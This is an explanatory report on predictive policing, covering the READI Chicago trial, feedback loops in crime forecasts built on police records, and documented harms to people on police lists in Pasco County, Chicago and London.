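The 65% fall has an unadjusted p-value of 0.05. This rises to 0.13 after correcting for the three outcomes tested, because each additional test increases the probability of a chance result. The fall is also based on a small number of arrests. Participants had 2.2 fewer arrests per 100 men, which works out at about 15 fewer among the roughly 1,228 men who received an offer.

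Bhatt and colleagues had planned to count arrests for shootings together with arrests for other serious violence. They separated the two when they saw how high the men's risk was. The change barely affected the index, but it produced the 65% fall in arrests for shootings. With the two kinds of arrest combined, their rounded figures imply a fall of about 18%.

Few shootings lead to an arrest, so the comparison also requires that READI did not change a shooter's chance of arrest. This is plausible but hard to check.

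The fall in shootings and homicides that led to arrests came mostly at weekends, when nobody was at work. If the fall was real, this suggests that the programme may have changed how the men behaved, rather than just taking up their time during the working day.

Bhatt and colleagues also weighted each crime by its estimated cost to society. On this measure READI saved between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant, a statistically significant result, against a cost of about $52,000. Shootings and homicides are so costly that the savings largely reflect the same small number of events, so this result is not separate evidence that the programme worked. The higher figure assumes that each arrest represents several crimes that police did not solve. Chicago police made an arrest in only 5% of non-fatal shootings in 2016, so at that rate one fewer arrest would count as 20 fewer shootings.

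Organisations close to the trial have described it very differently. In early 2023 the University of Chicago Urban Labs wrote that the programme "cost-effectively lowers involvement in shootings and homicides". By July the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *READI Chicago* (2023) had changed this to "may reduce" arrests for shootings and homicides. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI)*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, one of the trial's funders, leads with the lack of a significant effect on serious violence. The July wording fits the evidence best, because the trial leaves a real chance that READI prevents shootings but does not establish this.

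Longer follow-up could help, especially if it doesn't rely only on police records. In December 2025 Sara Heller presented results covering 40 months, including hospital records, at a seminar run by Columbia University's population research centre (CPRC, 2025). The talk was due to cover whether the earlier effects had lasted, but the announcement contains no figures.

A trial with younger people gives some reason to think such effects can last. Abdul-Razzak, Hallberg and colleagues (2025), in *Longer-Term Impacts of a Youth Behavioral Science Intervention*, followed young Chicagoans for up to five years after offering them six months of mentoring and group therapy. They report in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, that the programme continued to prevent arrests for up to four years. However, the trial measured arrests of any kind, which are far more common than shootings.

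### Why outreach referrals did better

READI's results differed significantly by how the men had been chosen (p = 0.03), and the main index fell significantly among those whom outreach workers referred. Bhatt and colleagues planned this comparison before they saw the results, so it is better evidence than a pattern found by searching through the data. But they also said in advance that it would be exploratory, because the groups were small.

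The difference does not show that the model selected the wrong men. It was built to find those at highest risk, and the men it selected had longer records of arrests and injuries than those the outreach workers chose. In the control group, men from both routes went on to similar rates of gun violence. But at nearly every level of predicted risk, the men the outreach workers chose were involved in gun violence more often than those the model selected, so the workers evidently knew of dangers that didn't appear in police records.

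Staff were also trying to judge who would benefit from the programme as well as who was in danger, and the model had not been built to predict who would benefit. They told interviewers that they passed over men who were not "ready", such as those still set on revenge or unwilling to attend sober.

Three-quarters of the men the workers referred had a below-average risk score or none at all, and violence among these men barely changed. The improvement was concentrated in the remaining quarter, whom both the workers and the model had identified as high-risk. Men with equally high scores whom only the model had identified showed no such improvement.

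One possible reason is that more of the outreach referrals took part, 78% against 37% of the men the model chose. Outreach workers often couldn't find the men the model chose, and some of those they did find were less trusting or already had jobs. But the higher participation rate can't explain why only the high scorers among the outreach referrals improved, because referrals joined at much the same rate whatever their scores. The referrals also didn't consistently work more hours than men with similar scores whom the model chose.

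The trial can't show whether the explanation is that outreach workers recognise men who are ready to change or that they already had the men's trust. If they recognise readiness, a city should let them nominate people and use the model to narrow the list. If trust is the explanation, the city could instead spend more time building it with the men whom only the model finds.

Low participation also makes the model's results hard to interpret. Suppose READI halved the chance that a participant would be shot. With 55% taking part, the rate among all the men offered a place would fall by only about 27%. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 1,500 men in each group, more than READI had, for an 80% chance of detecting that fall. With 37% taking part, the fall would be less than 19%, and the model selected only some of the men. READI may well have helped those men without the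 trial detecting it.

### Focused deterrence

In focused deterrence, people at high risk of violence get a warning and an offer of help. A 2012 review by the criminologists Anthony Braga and David Weisburd, which Saunders and colleagues cite, found the approach promising for reducing crime and violence.

Studies of focused deterrence provide limited evidence about forecasting because police and community partners chose the people by hand. This supports Abt's view that focused deterrence is not really predictive policing. All but one of the studies also measured crime in the surrounding area rather than among the people who received warnings. A fall in an area's crime may be a better result than a fall among a few individuals, but it does not show that the right people received the warnings.

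Chicago had used similar meetings long before its list, as part of Project Safe Neighborhoods, a federal programme that also brought tougher gun policing and federal prosecutions. Grunwald and Papachristos (2017), in *Project Safe Neighborhoods in Chicago*, cite evidence that such programmes reduced crime in their first few years. Because the programmes combined policing, prosecutions and warnings, the reduction can't be attributed to the meetings alone.

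*Can Gun Violence be Deterred at Low Cost?* (Aboaba and Chalfin, 2024), a randomized trial in New York, came closer to testing the warnings themselves. Its participants were people on parole who had a violent felony conviction or a past gun arrest. At a group meeting, officials told them what punishment they would face for reoffending and offered community services. Parole violations fell by 15%, but gun violence did not fall. This suggests that a warning and an offer of services are not enough by themselves to reduce gun violence. The trial does not refute the 2012 review, because one meeting is a much weaker programme than a city-wide campaign.

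The evidence for arresting or imprisoning people thought to be dangerous is weaker still. Saunders and colleagues describe a police unit in Washington, DC, that increased arrests of repeat offenders, but the study of the unit did not measure whether crime fell. They also cite research on "three strikes" laws, which impose very long sentences on people with several convictions. That research linked the laws to more homicides and found no significant effect on crime rates.

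### Does the response matter more than the forecast?

Conditional supporters such as Berk and those who would use forecasts only to offer help both put great weight on what happens after a forecast. Chicago's first list and Operation LASER in Los Angeles partly support this view, because both police departments had names but no consistent plan for what to do about them. Making the lists more accurate would not have solved that problem.

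| Programme | Who chose the people | What they received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago's 2013 list | A model, then headquarters staff | Mostly extra police contact | No detectable change in shootings suffered, more arrests for shootings |
| Operation LASER | A points formula or officers' suggestions | Letters, visits, checks or nothing | Effect of the list unknown |
| READI | A model, outreach workers, or prisons and the jail | Work, therapy and support | No significant change in the main index, large falls among outreach referrals |
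| New York meetings | Parole status and criminal record | One warning and an offer of services | No fall in gun violence |

These studies are not firm evidence that services reduce violence and police contact does not. READI's overall result was also null, and RAND's study of the list could easily have missed a benefit. The two programmes served different people in different years, and READI's evaluation was much stronger. No trial has randomly assigned people selected by one model to either police visits or services.

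READI also provides the best evidence that the choice of people matters. It offered all participants the same work and therapy, but the results varied with how the participants had been chosen. A city that bought a good service and used a forecast to choose who received it might therefore see little benefit, even if the forecast were accurate. The service has to suit the people selected, and a model trained only to predict who will be shot does not predict who would respond to the service.

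This could be partly due to a lack of data. Researchers could use the results of a trial like READI, which show which men received an offer and what happened to them, to train a model to estimate how much each man would benefit. But they would need a much larger trial, because differences in benefit between kinds of men are harder to measure than the average benefit, and READI's 2,456 men were too few to measure even the average with confidence.

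### Individual scores or whole groups?

A simpler alternative is to offer help to everyone in a high-risk group, such as a school or neighbourhood, without scoring individuals. The best-known evidence for this comes from education. Perdomo and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined nearly a decade of data from a system that predicts which pupils will drop out. The system ranked pupils accurately, but they could not rule out that it had no effect on graduation. They argue that the state could direct help just as efficiently using only information about schools and districts, because differences between schools and districts account for so much of the risk of dropping out.

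Gun violence in Chicago is also concentrated by place, but selecting individuals seems to add more there. READI's control group suffered shootings and homicides at 2.7 times the rate of men aged 18 to 34 in the same neighbourhoods (11 per 100 men against 4.1). Whether this closer targeting is worthwhile depends on what the service costs.

Suppose a programme cost $52,000 per person, as READI did, and halved every participant's risk. Among men like those in READI, it would prevent 5.5 shootings per 100 participants, at about $950,000 each. Among all young men in those neighbourhoods, it would prevent about two per 100, at roughly $2.5 million each. Heller and colleagues valued a gunshot injury at $2.3 million, so the programme would be well worth its cost if participants were selected individually, but not quite worth it if it were offered to every young man in the area. At $10,000 per person,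 it would be worth offering to all of them, without using risk scores.

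## Do forecasts built on police records feed on themselves?

Forecasts built on police records can create a feedback loop when the records consist mainly of offences that officers find for themselves, such as drug possession. The loop is much weaker when victims report most of the crimes, as with burglary, and patrols that deter crime can even reverse it. The evidence for a runaway loop comes from mathematics and simulations, and no field trial was run in a way that could have revealed one.

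### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) starts with a simple model in which one officer covers two districts. Each day the officer visits one district, chosen at random with a probability proportional to the number of crimes on record there. Only crimes the officer finds are added to the record. Mathematicians call this an urn model because the record works like an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each district. The officer draws a ball to choose a district, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour after finding a crime there.

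Suppose a visit has a 10% chance of turning up a crime in district A and an 11% chance in district B. To match patrols to crime, police should send 52.4% of them to B (11 out of every 21). Each district starts with ten discoveries on record, and to keep the arithmetic short, police update the split every 100 patrols. On average, this happens:

| Patrols so far | Discoveries on record in A | Discoveries on record in B | B's share of the next patrols |
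|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 50.0% |
| 100 | 15.0 | 15.5 | 50.8% |
| 200 | 19.9 | 21.1 | 51.4% |
| 300 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 51.9% |
| 500 | 34.4 | 38.2 | 52.7% |

After the first round, police find more crime in B because it has slightly more crime and because they look there more often. The records don't separate these two causes, so B's share passes the correct 52.4% in the fifth round and keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets every patrol, even though it has only slightly more crime.

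The drift can be very slow, though. At these rates, B would get 60% of the patrols only after about 16,000 patrols, or 44 years at one a day. The drift is faster if the crime rates differ more. It is also faster if the software discards old records, because each new discovery then carries more weight.

Luck can distort the split much sooner. If the two districts had identical crime, the split would settle wherever the early discoveries happened to push it, rather than at half and half. If each district started with ten discoveries, B's final share would fall between 29% and 71% in 95% of cases. Police would never learn that the districts were alike, because the one they visited less would keep producing fewer discoveries.

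### Correcting for where police looked

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that police discover, and a larger share of them where police patrol more often. Suppose districts A and B have the same crime rate, but A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols and B gets 100. If one patrol in ten finds a crime, police record 90 in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of A's discoveries and 10% of B's leaves nine in each. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people they were more likely to interview.

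A simulation split patrols between the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug crime. Estimates of drug use implied that the area with more recorded crime should receive 56.7% of the patrols. Without correction, the urn model eventually sent every patrol there. Filtering the records brought the share close to 56.7%. Filtering also worked on PredPol's aftershock model, though the forecasts remained noisy. Police could use this method without changing the software.

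But the correction only accounts for how often officers visit. If they search people more aggressively in one district and find twice as many offences per visit, the corrected record will still show twice as much crime there.

### Crime that people report and crime that police find

Police learn of most crimes from the public. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites estimates that victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that reach the police, while officers on the scene report about 6%. Residents keep reporting crimes in a district after officers stop visiting it, and these reports pull the forecast back towards the true rate.

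Ensign and colleagues give a formula for records that mix the two kinds of crime. Applied to the districts with rates of 10% and 11%, it gives these long-run results:

| Weight of police discoveries in the record | B's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 6% | 52.5% |
| 0% | 52.4% (correct) |

Public reports cannot entirely remove the error, as Ensign and colleagues stress, but by their own formula the remaining error is often small. Even for the two Oakland areas, which differ more, weighting reports and discoveries equally would send about 60% of patrols to the busier area instead of 56.7%. However, they found that PredPol's algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback when the record included many reports, so the problem may be worse in real software than in the urn model. The formula also assumes that people report the same share of crime everywhere,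 whether or not police are around.

The danger is therefore greatest for offences without a victim to call the police, such as drug possession.

### Drug records in Oakland

The best-known study of such a loop is a simulation, so no officer acted on its forecasts. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's police records of drug crime and noted which squares of the city it would have marked on each day of 2011. They also estimated where drug users lived, by applying a national health survey to a synthetic population resembling Oakland's, and compared these estimates with the police records.

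Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. The algorithm would have directed police to Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

This part of the study shows how bias in records can pass into a forecast even without a feedback loop. To simulate a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added these extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The forecasts increasingly concentrated crime in the squares the algorithm had already marked. Because Lum and Isaac chose the 20% figure themselves, the simulation doesn't show whether patrols actually uncover more crime.

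PredPol replied that it leaves out drug crimes because officers can enforce those laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. This is a reasonable defence of its product, but it also concedes the main point about drug records. Other critics objected that people do not always use drugs where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, and that most drug use happens indoors. Lum added that the loop would appear even if the estimates of drug use were wrong, because it depends only on police finding extra crime where the software sends them.

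### What patrols did to the record in one American city

Researchers can measure whether patrols add crimes to the record or prevent them. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) did so in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019 its police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol was predicting, which changed the squares on officers' maps. The software kept generating the old squares in the background, so Jabri could compare squares on the officers' maps with similar squares that officers no longer saw.

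For every 1,000 marked squares per shift, there were about 2.9 fewer serious property and violent crimes, compared with an average of 9.3. Calls about shots fired rose by about 0.6, compared with an average of 0.5, perhaps because officers heard shots or residents called more readily with police nearby. Traffic incidents also seemed to rise, by 0.8 compared with an average of 1.7, but the increase was only marginally significant.

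The direction of the loop therefore depends on the type of crime. Patrols that prevent robberies lower the next forecast for the same square, while patrols that lead to more calls about gunfire raise it. PredPol used both kinds of data in this city, and the fall in serious crime was about five times the rise in calls, so the loop was probably self-limiting overall. A police force that added traffic offences to the data would risk the self-reinforcing loop that Lum and Isaac simulated. Jabri had no data on where officers actually went, and the fall in serious crime only just reached statistical significance, so these estimates need repeating elsewhere.

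### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses data from the Los Angeles trial to compare arrests of Black, Latino and white people on days when officers received an algorithm's map with those on days when they received an analyst's map. The totals below combine the trial's three divisions, with North Hollywood's figures adjusted for its smaller number of algorithm days.

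| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests across the divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black people's share of them | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Arrests inside the marked squares | 169 | 326 |
| Black people's share of them | 48.5% | 55.8% |

Across whole divisions, the algorithm made almost no difference to who was arrested. Inside the marked squares, arrests nearly doubled and Black people's share of them rose, but the study's test, which compared like with like within each division, found no significant difference by ethnic group (p = 0.40). The squares had so few arrests that the test could have detected only a large change. A simple calculation from the combined counts gives a 95% interval for the change in Black people's share from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 17.

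The extra arrests seem to reflect extra crime. The algorithm's squares contained two to three times as many recorded crimes as the analysts' squares, and arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. If officers had been recording many more minor offences that they discovered themselves, arrests per crime would probably have risen, because an officer who discovers an offence can usually make an arrest.

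However, the trial could not have detected a feedback loop. Police used one of the two maps each day, chosen at random, and crimes from all days went into the same record, which the software used for its next forecast. Any loop would therefore have affected the results for both maps. The analysts also worked from police data, so the trial could show only whether the algorithm was worse than they were, as The Markup (2021) pointed out. The trial counted only arrests, which make up about 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public.

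Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom co-founded PredPol, acknowledge limits to their result. They write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a police force uses data on arrests or discretionary offences, or adds personal information.

Jabri compared marked squares with squares not marked on any map, and did find a racial difference. In and around the marked squares, arrests for serious violence fell among white people but not among Black people. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because directed patrols may widen the gap in arrests whether an analyst or an algorithm chooses the squares. If so, the Los Angeles comparison would not show it.

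### Software against simpler maps in Baltimore

Police who stop using predictive software must still choose where to patrol, and ordinary hot-spot maps use the same records. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using PredPol's algorithm and two hot-spot maps, one based on the past month's crimes and the other on at least a year's. Its eight scenarios varied the number of officers, the type of crime, and whether the record included public reports or only what officers detected.

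PredPol had the highest average accuracy in seven of the eight scenarios, and the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime in six. But its forecasts deteriorated faster on most measures. Patrols became more unequal across neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios under PredPol, compared with six under the one-month map and three under the longer one. By the last day, the longer map was the most accurate in six scenarios, so a longer simulation might have reversed the ranking.

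The direction of the bias also depended on which crimes the data covered. PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but mostly towards white neighbourhoods when it used records of all crimes.

The simulation probably exaggerates the feedback loop. Semsar and colleagues assumed that one officer in a neighbourhood would detect half of that day's crimes and that three would detect 87.5%, far more than real patrols find. They also treated the city's crime records as complete and left out deterrence, which Jabri's results suggest could outweigh the discovery of extra crimes. The simulation's comparison between methods is more useful than its effect sizes, and gives no reason to think that replacing the software with a simple map would remove the loop.

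### How a loop forms around a person

In person-based forecasting, police contact can raise someone's score, and the higher score can bring more contact. Operation LASER's formula allowed this because it added a point for each "quality" contact with officers. Suppose two men have 15 points each, and one gets the last place on a division's list by chance. If officers stop him six times over the next year and each stop counts, he has 21 points to the other man's 15, though neither has done anything new. He then easily keeps his place at the next update. The department's unwritten rule that contacts counted only if a gun was involved would have weakened this loop if officers followed it.

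Reports from the public do less to limit this feedback in forecasts about people than in forecasts about places. A burglary victim can tell police where the burglary happened but usually not who did it, so a person's record depends more than a place's on whom officers stop, investigate and arrest. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* that the chance of arrest for violent crimes in 16 American states varied widely by place and type of offence. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) calls arrest "a biased, and therefore flawed, metric for recidivism".

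The loop can also be hard to detect. Suppose two men commit the same offences, but police watch one more closely and catch him twice as often. A model trained on arrests will assign him twice the risk, and later arrests will seem to confirm it. The model could be perfectly calibrated and still reflect police attention instead of behaviour.

No study has measured how strong this feedback loop is. The extra shooting arrests among people on Chicago's 2013 list are consistent with one, but there were too few of them, and they have too many other possible explanations, to be good evidence.

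### Remedies, in simulations and in use

Training a model to predict an outcome that police do not produce would keep police attention from skewing the outcome data. This has been tried outside a simulation in Chicago, where READI used a model related to the one that predicts gunshot injuries to choose some of its participants. That model did not exaggerate Black men's risk overall. It still uses arrests as inputs, so a needless arrest could raise a person's score. But if police began making many such arrests, retraining the model on new injuries would reduce the weight it gives arrests. Retraining a model that predicts arrests would not make this correction. For places, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) note in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* that combining police, hospital and ambulance data can identify lasting hot spots of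 violence. No records comparable to hospital data exist for burglary or drug dealing.

If arrests are the only label for offending, a model that uses less information may predict offending better. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) describes an artificial example in which a complex model predicts arrests better than a simple one but, under some assumptions, predicts offending worse. This is because some of the extra information helps predict where police make arrests but not who offends.

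Police already use forecasts based mainly on reported crime, including in the Los Angeles trial. This limits the feedback from crimes that police discover themselves, but people do not report crime equally. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research showing that residents are more willing to report crime if they see the police as just and legitimate. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá in which districts that reported less crime got fewer predicted hot spots than they should have, even though the model used no arrest data. If this neglect made residents trust the police less, they might report even less crime, which would start a different feedback loop.

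*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes looking for gaps in crime reporting by comparing each area's pattern of reports with those of similar areas. Police could use an unusual pattern to decide where to investigate further, but not to work out how much crime was missing from the records.

Random patrols would provide a more direct check. Police could send, say, 5% of patrols to squares chosen by chance and record how much crime officers found per visit. In Southwest Los Angeles, where the algorithm's squares contained 4.7% of crimes and random squares 1.0%, this would have reduced the share of crime in the patrolled squares only to about 4.5%. About 200 random visits to each of two districts would usually be enough to tell a 10% discovery rate from a 20% one, but telling 10% from 11% would take about 15,000 visits to each.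 Random patrols could therefore reveal only large distortions in the police record. The trials in Los Angeles, Shreveport and Philadelphia did not include random patrols, and Ensign and colleagues tested their own correction only in simulations.

Stopping people at random to check a list of individuals would be far more intrusive. A police force could instead hide a random share of the scores from its officers and compare later arrests among people with equally high scores. If those with visible scores were arrested more often for minor offences such as drug possession, the scores probably led to some of the arrests that seemed to confirm them. Jabri's study could make much the same comparison for places because the software happened to keep generating squares that officers never saw.

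## What happens to the people who are flagged?

In the worst cases, police have harassed flagged people and their families for years, and rival gangs have obtained the home addresses of people on a leaked list. Court settlements, regulators and reporters have established that these things happened. Hardly anyone has counted how often, so it is unclear what usually happens to a person who is flagged. The best-documented cases come from Pasco County in Florida, Chicago and London.

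### Pasco County's "prolific offenders"

In 2011 the Pasco County sheriff's office began choosing people it thought likely to offend again, using staff judgement and a points score based on arrests and other intelligence. John Hollywood of RAND told the National Academies workshop that it is debatable whether such a method counts as true prediction, but the office's manual described the people on the list as having "taken to a career of crime". *Targeted*, a Tampa Bay Times investigation (McGrory and Bedi, 2020), found that the programme had included almost 1,000 people in five years. At least one in ten was under 18, and some of the young people had only one or two arrests.

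Deputies made thousands of visits to these people and their families, often at night, according to R Street. They looked for minor violations such as long grass, missing house numbers, unvaccinated pets and tinted windows on parked cars. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), written for the Institute for Justice, the law firm that sued the sheriff, describes the evidence. The firm naturally chose the most damaging material, but much of it came from the sheriff's own staff. One deputy wrote in an email that the goal was "to get them to move away or go to prison". Another told his supervisor that his main achievement of the year was helping to get people evicted from 13 addresses, and the supervisor praised him. In body-camera footage, a deputy tells a colleague that they will "keep on harassing them, every single day".

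The sheriff settled in December 2024, just before the trial. Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024) reported that the office paid the four plaintiffs $105,000 and agreed not to create a similar programme. The office also admitted to three constitutional violations. The deputies' visits went beyond walking up to a front door and knocking, which anyone may do, and so breached the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches and seizures. The visits also interfered with family relationships, which the First Amendment protects, and with the plaintiffs' liberty, which the Fourteenth protects.

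The sheriff's office said afterwards that it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe", and that a court had found its written policies constitutional (FOX 13 News' *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*). That finding is compatible with the admissions, which concern what deputies did at the plaintiffs' homes. The settlement doesn't establish that every visit to the other listed people was unlawful. But the emails and the performance review suggest that some staff thought the programme's purpose was to drive people out, so better-written policies might not have helped.

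The office also kept a list of schoolchildren. According to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program That Targeted Students*, it could mark a child as "at risk" for one D grade in a semester, three or four absences in a quarter, or being the victim of a personal crime. A later instalment of the Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted* found five passages in the office's documentation about identifying children likely to become criminals. The office could not produce any instructions telling school officers to interpret the list differently. It counted being a victim, which is a good reason to offer a child help, towards treating the child as a future offender.

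Racial bias does not seem to explain what happened in Pasco. The Tampa Bay Times found no disproportionate targeting by race, according to The Daily Beast. A list could therefore pass an audit for racial bias and still lead to harassment.

### Robert McDaniel in Chicago

In the summer of 2013 a Chicago police commander, Barbara West, called unannounced at the home of Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old on the city's first list of people at risk of gun violence. Gorner's *Chicago police use ‘heat list’ to prevent violence* describes a cordial visit in which West clearly warned McDaniel to commit no more crimes or face the consequences. She knew that his best friend had been killed, and said that the same could happen to him. McDaniel had been arrested several times but had only one minor conviction, according to Knight Science Journalism.

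This thin record does not prove that the score was wrong, though critics often cite it as proof. The model used links to homicide victims, and a young man whose best friend has just been killed may well be in danger whatever his own record. The mistake was to respond with a warning to stop offending, which treats a likely victim as a likely offender. Hollywood told the workshop that people widely saw the list as a "bad guy list" even though it mainly predicted victims.

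McDaniel was later shot twice. Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice* draws on a feature by Matt Stroud in The Verge, in which McDaniel said that people in his neighbourhood took the police attention as a sign that he was an informer. If he is right, the visit helped cause the shootings it was meant to prevent. But he was on the list because the model rated him likely to be shot, so he might have been shot without the visit.

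Separating these explanations requires comparing many listed and unlisted people, and RAND's comparison included too few to rule out even a large rise in shootings of people on the list.

### London's Gangs Matrix

The Metropolitan Police began using the Gangs Matrix in 2012, after the riots of summer 2011, to rank suspected gang members. Officers were supposed to have reliable intelligence from more than one source before adding someone. They then scored the person on evidence such as violent offences and access to weapons, and graded them red, amber or green. The Matrix also scored people as victims. It was an intelligence list with a points system, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of statistical forecasts. But public bodies have examined its effects on the people listed more closely than they have for almost any other list.

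The Metropolitan Police's Gang Violence Matrix held 3,881 people at its peak in August 2017 (Mayor of London's *Hundreds of young Londoners removed from Met's Gang Violence Matrix* (2022)). The first official review covered more than 7,000 people who had been on it at some point. According to the Mayor of London's *Mayor publishes Gangs Matrix review* (2018), 80% were Black and three-quarters were under 25. People stayed on the list for more than two years on average, and at any time 38% had a harm score of zero, the lowest possible.

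The *Gangs Matrix Review* (2018), an impact assessment by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime, found that young Black men were over-represented on the Matrix, even after taking into account that they are more likely than others in London to be victims or perpetrators of serious violence. That higher likelihood would explain some of the disparity, but the review says that gaps in the data made it impossible to prove or disprove that discrimination explained the rest.

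A month earlier, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data regulator, had accepted that the database had a valid purpose but found serious breaches of data protection law in how police used it (ICO statement, November 2018). The Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims from perpetrators. Police shared it wholesale with other organisations, often without agreeing how they could use it, and did not separate high-risk people from low-risk ones. Some boroughs kept informal lists of people they had removed from the Matrix, and continued to monitor them even after intelligence showed they had left their gangs. The ICO gave the police six months to comply, and was later satisfied that they had done so after they removed 374 people (Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with Gangs Matrix enforcement notice*).

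The mayor's review also concluded that the Matrix reduced both offending and victimization among those listed. According to the Metropolitan Police, people received more and more convictions, cautions and warnings before joining the list, far fewer once they were on it, and fewer still after they left. The police infer from this that the Matrix "saves lives".

That pattern would probably appear even if the list did nothing. Police might add a man who averages one offence a year after a year in which he commits three. He would probably commit fewer the next year whether they added him or not. People also tend to offend less as they get older, and some of those listed may have been in prison. Changes after people left the list are no better as evidence, because police removed people who already seemed to be less active. Awate Suleiman, a musician who later took the police to court over the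 Matrix, says the mayor's office told critics that its researchers had allowed for ageing. But MOPAC concedes that it could not identify the reasons for the fall, so the claim that the Matrix prevented violence remains unproven.

Suleiman and the campaign group UNJUST UK settled their case in November 2022. Liberty, which brought the case, reports in *Met to overhaul ‘racist’ Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022) that the police conceded they had operated the Matrix unlawfully and breached the right to private and family life. The Metropolitan Police also removed more than 1,100 low-risk people, 65% of those listed, but still called the Matrix "an effective tool" in *Gangs Violence Matrix to be redesigned as focus on tackling violence continues* (2022).

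The Metropolitan Police closed the Gangs Violence Matrix in February 2024. Jacques (2024), in *MPS to decommission Gangs Violence Matrix*, reports that the police now rank people with a different tool, the Violence Harm Assessment, which scores violence in general, not only gang violence. London therefore still has a list of people scored for risk, so the closure is better evidence against the Matrix than against listing people at all.

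### Which harms have been measured

Stops and visits are the easiest harm to count, because officers often record them. RAND found that people on Chicago's 2013 list had more recorded encounters with police than similar people did. In London, people had less involvement with the police after leaving the Matrix, though some of them were probably less active by then. Neither finding shows whether the encounters were polite or hostile. The Pasco evidence clearly shows hostility, but not how many of the nearly 1,000 people targeted were treated as the plaintiffs were.

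Evidence about arrests and charges is thinner, because RAND found only a handful of extra arrests for shootings among listed people. Chicago also ran a programme called Targeted Repeat-Offender Apprehension and Prosecution, which sought tougher prosecution and longer imprisonment. Andrew Ferguson told the workshop that someone might spend more time in jail under it because they were on the list. If so, two people could receive different punishments for the same crime because of a forecast. The published evaluations do not count how often this happened before the programme ended in 2019.

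The evidence that being known to be on a list is dangerous comes partly from McDaniel's testimony and partly from a leak in London. In January 2017 a worker at Newham Council emailed an unredacted copy of the local Matrix to 44 recipients. It gave the names, addresses and alleged gangs of 203 people, and rival gang members later obtained photographs of it through Snapchat (BBC News' *Newham Council fined £145,000 over gangs list leak*). Newham had several serious incidents of gang violence that year, and some of the victims were on the leaked list. The ICO fined the council for the leak but could not say whether it had caused any of the attacks. As in McDaniel's case, the cause is hard to establish because people on a gangs list are already at higher risk of attack.

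Lists can also affect people's lives outside policing. Liberty says the police shared Matrix data with schools, housing providers, the benefits department and the Home Office, which put people at risk of exclusion from school, eviction, loss of benefits and deportation. The ICO confirmed the excessive sharing, and its later summary, *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix*, quotes the former commissioner's concern that being listed could damage someone's chances of getting housing or a job. Neither Liberty nor the ICO gives the number of people who lost a home, a school place or a job this way. Landlords don't have to explain why they turn someone down, so such losses would be hard to trace.

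Some of the people harmed were never flagged. Three of the four Pasco plaintiffs were parents of listed children (Institute for Justice, 2025), and in one video a deputy tells a mother that he is writing her citations because her son is on the list. Everyone living at the 13 addresses that the deputy boasted of would have lost their home, including people who were not on the list. In London, Suleiman feared for years that he was on the Matrix after repeated arrests for offences he did not commit. He turned out not to be on it, but he says the anxiety sometimes kept him from leaving the house. No study has estimated how many relatives or neighbours a list affects, and an evaluation that follows only the flagged people will miss them.

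Lawyers and reporters look for the worst cases, so these examples show what can happen, not what usually does. Little may happen to many flagged people, as seems to have been the case with Operation LASER in Los Angeles. This uncertainty matters for the rough test in the help-only argument, because researchers can now estimate a list's precision reasonably well but have almost no figures on how much police lists harm people flagged by mistake.

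### Can a score justify a stop?

In the United States, police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone against their will. Since *Terry v. Ohio* in 1968, the Supreme Court has required officers to point to specific facts suggesting that the person has committed a crime, is committing one or is about to. A hunch is not enough, but the standard is lower than the probable cause needed for an arrest. Without reasonable suspicion, an officer may still start a conversation, but the person may walk away.

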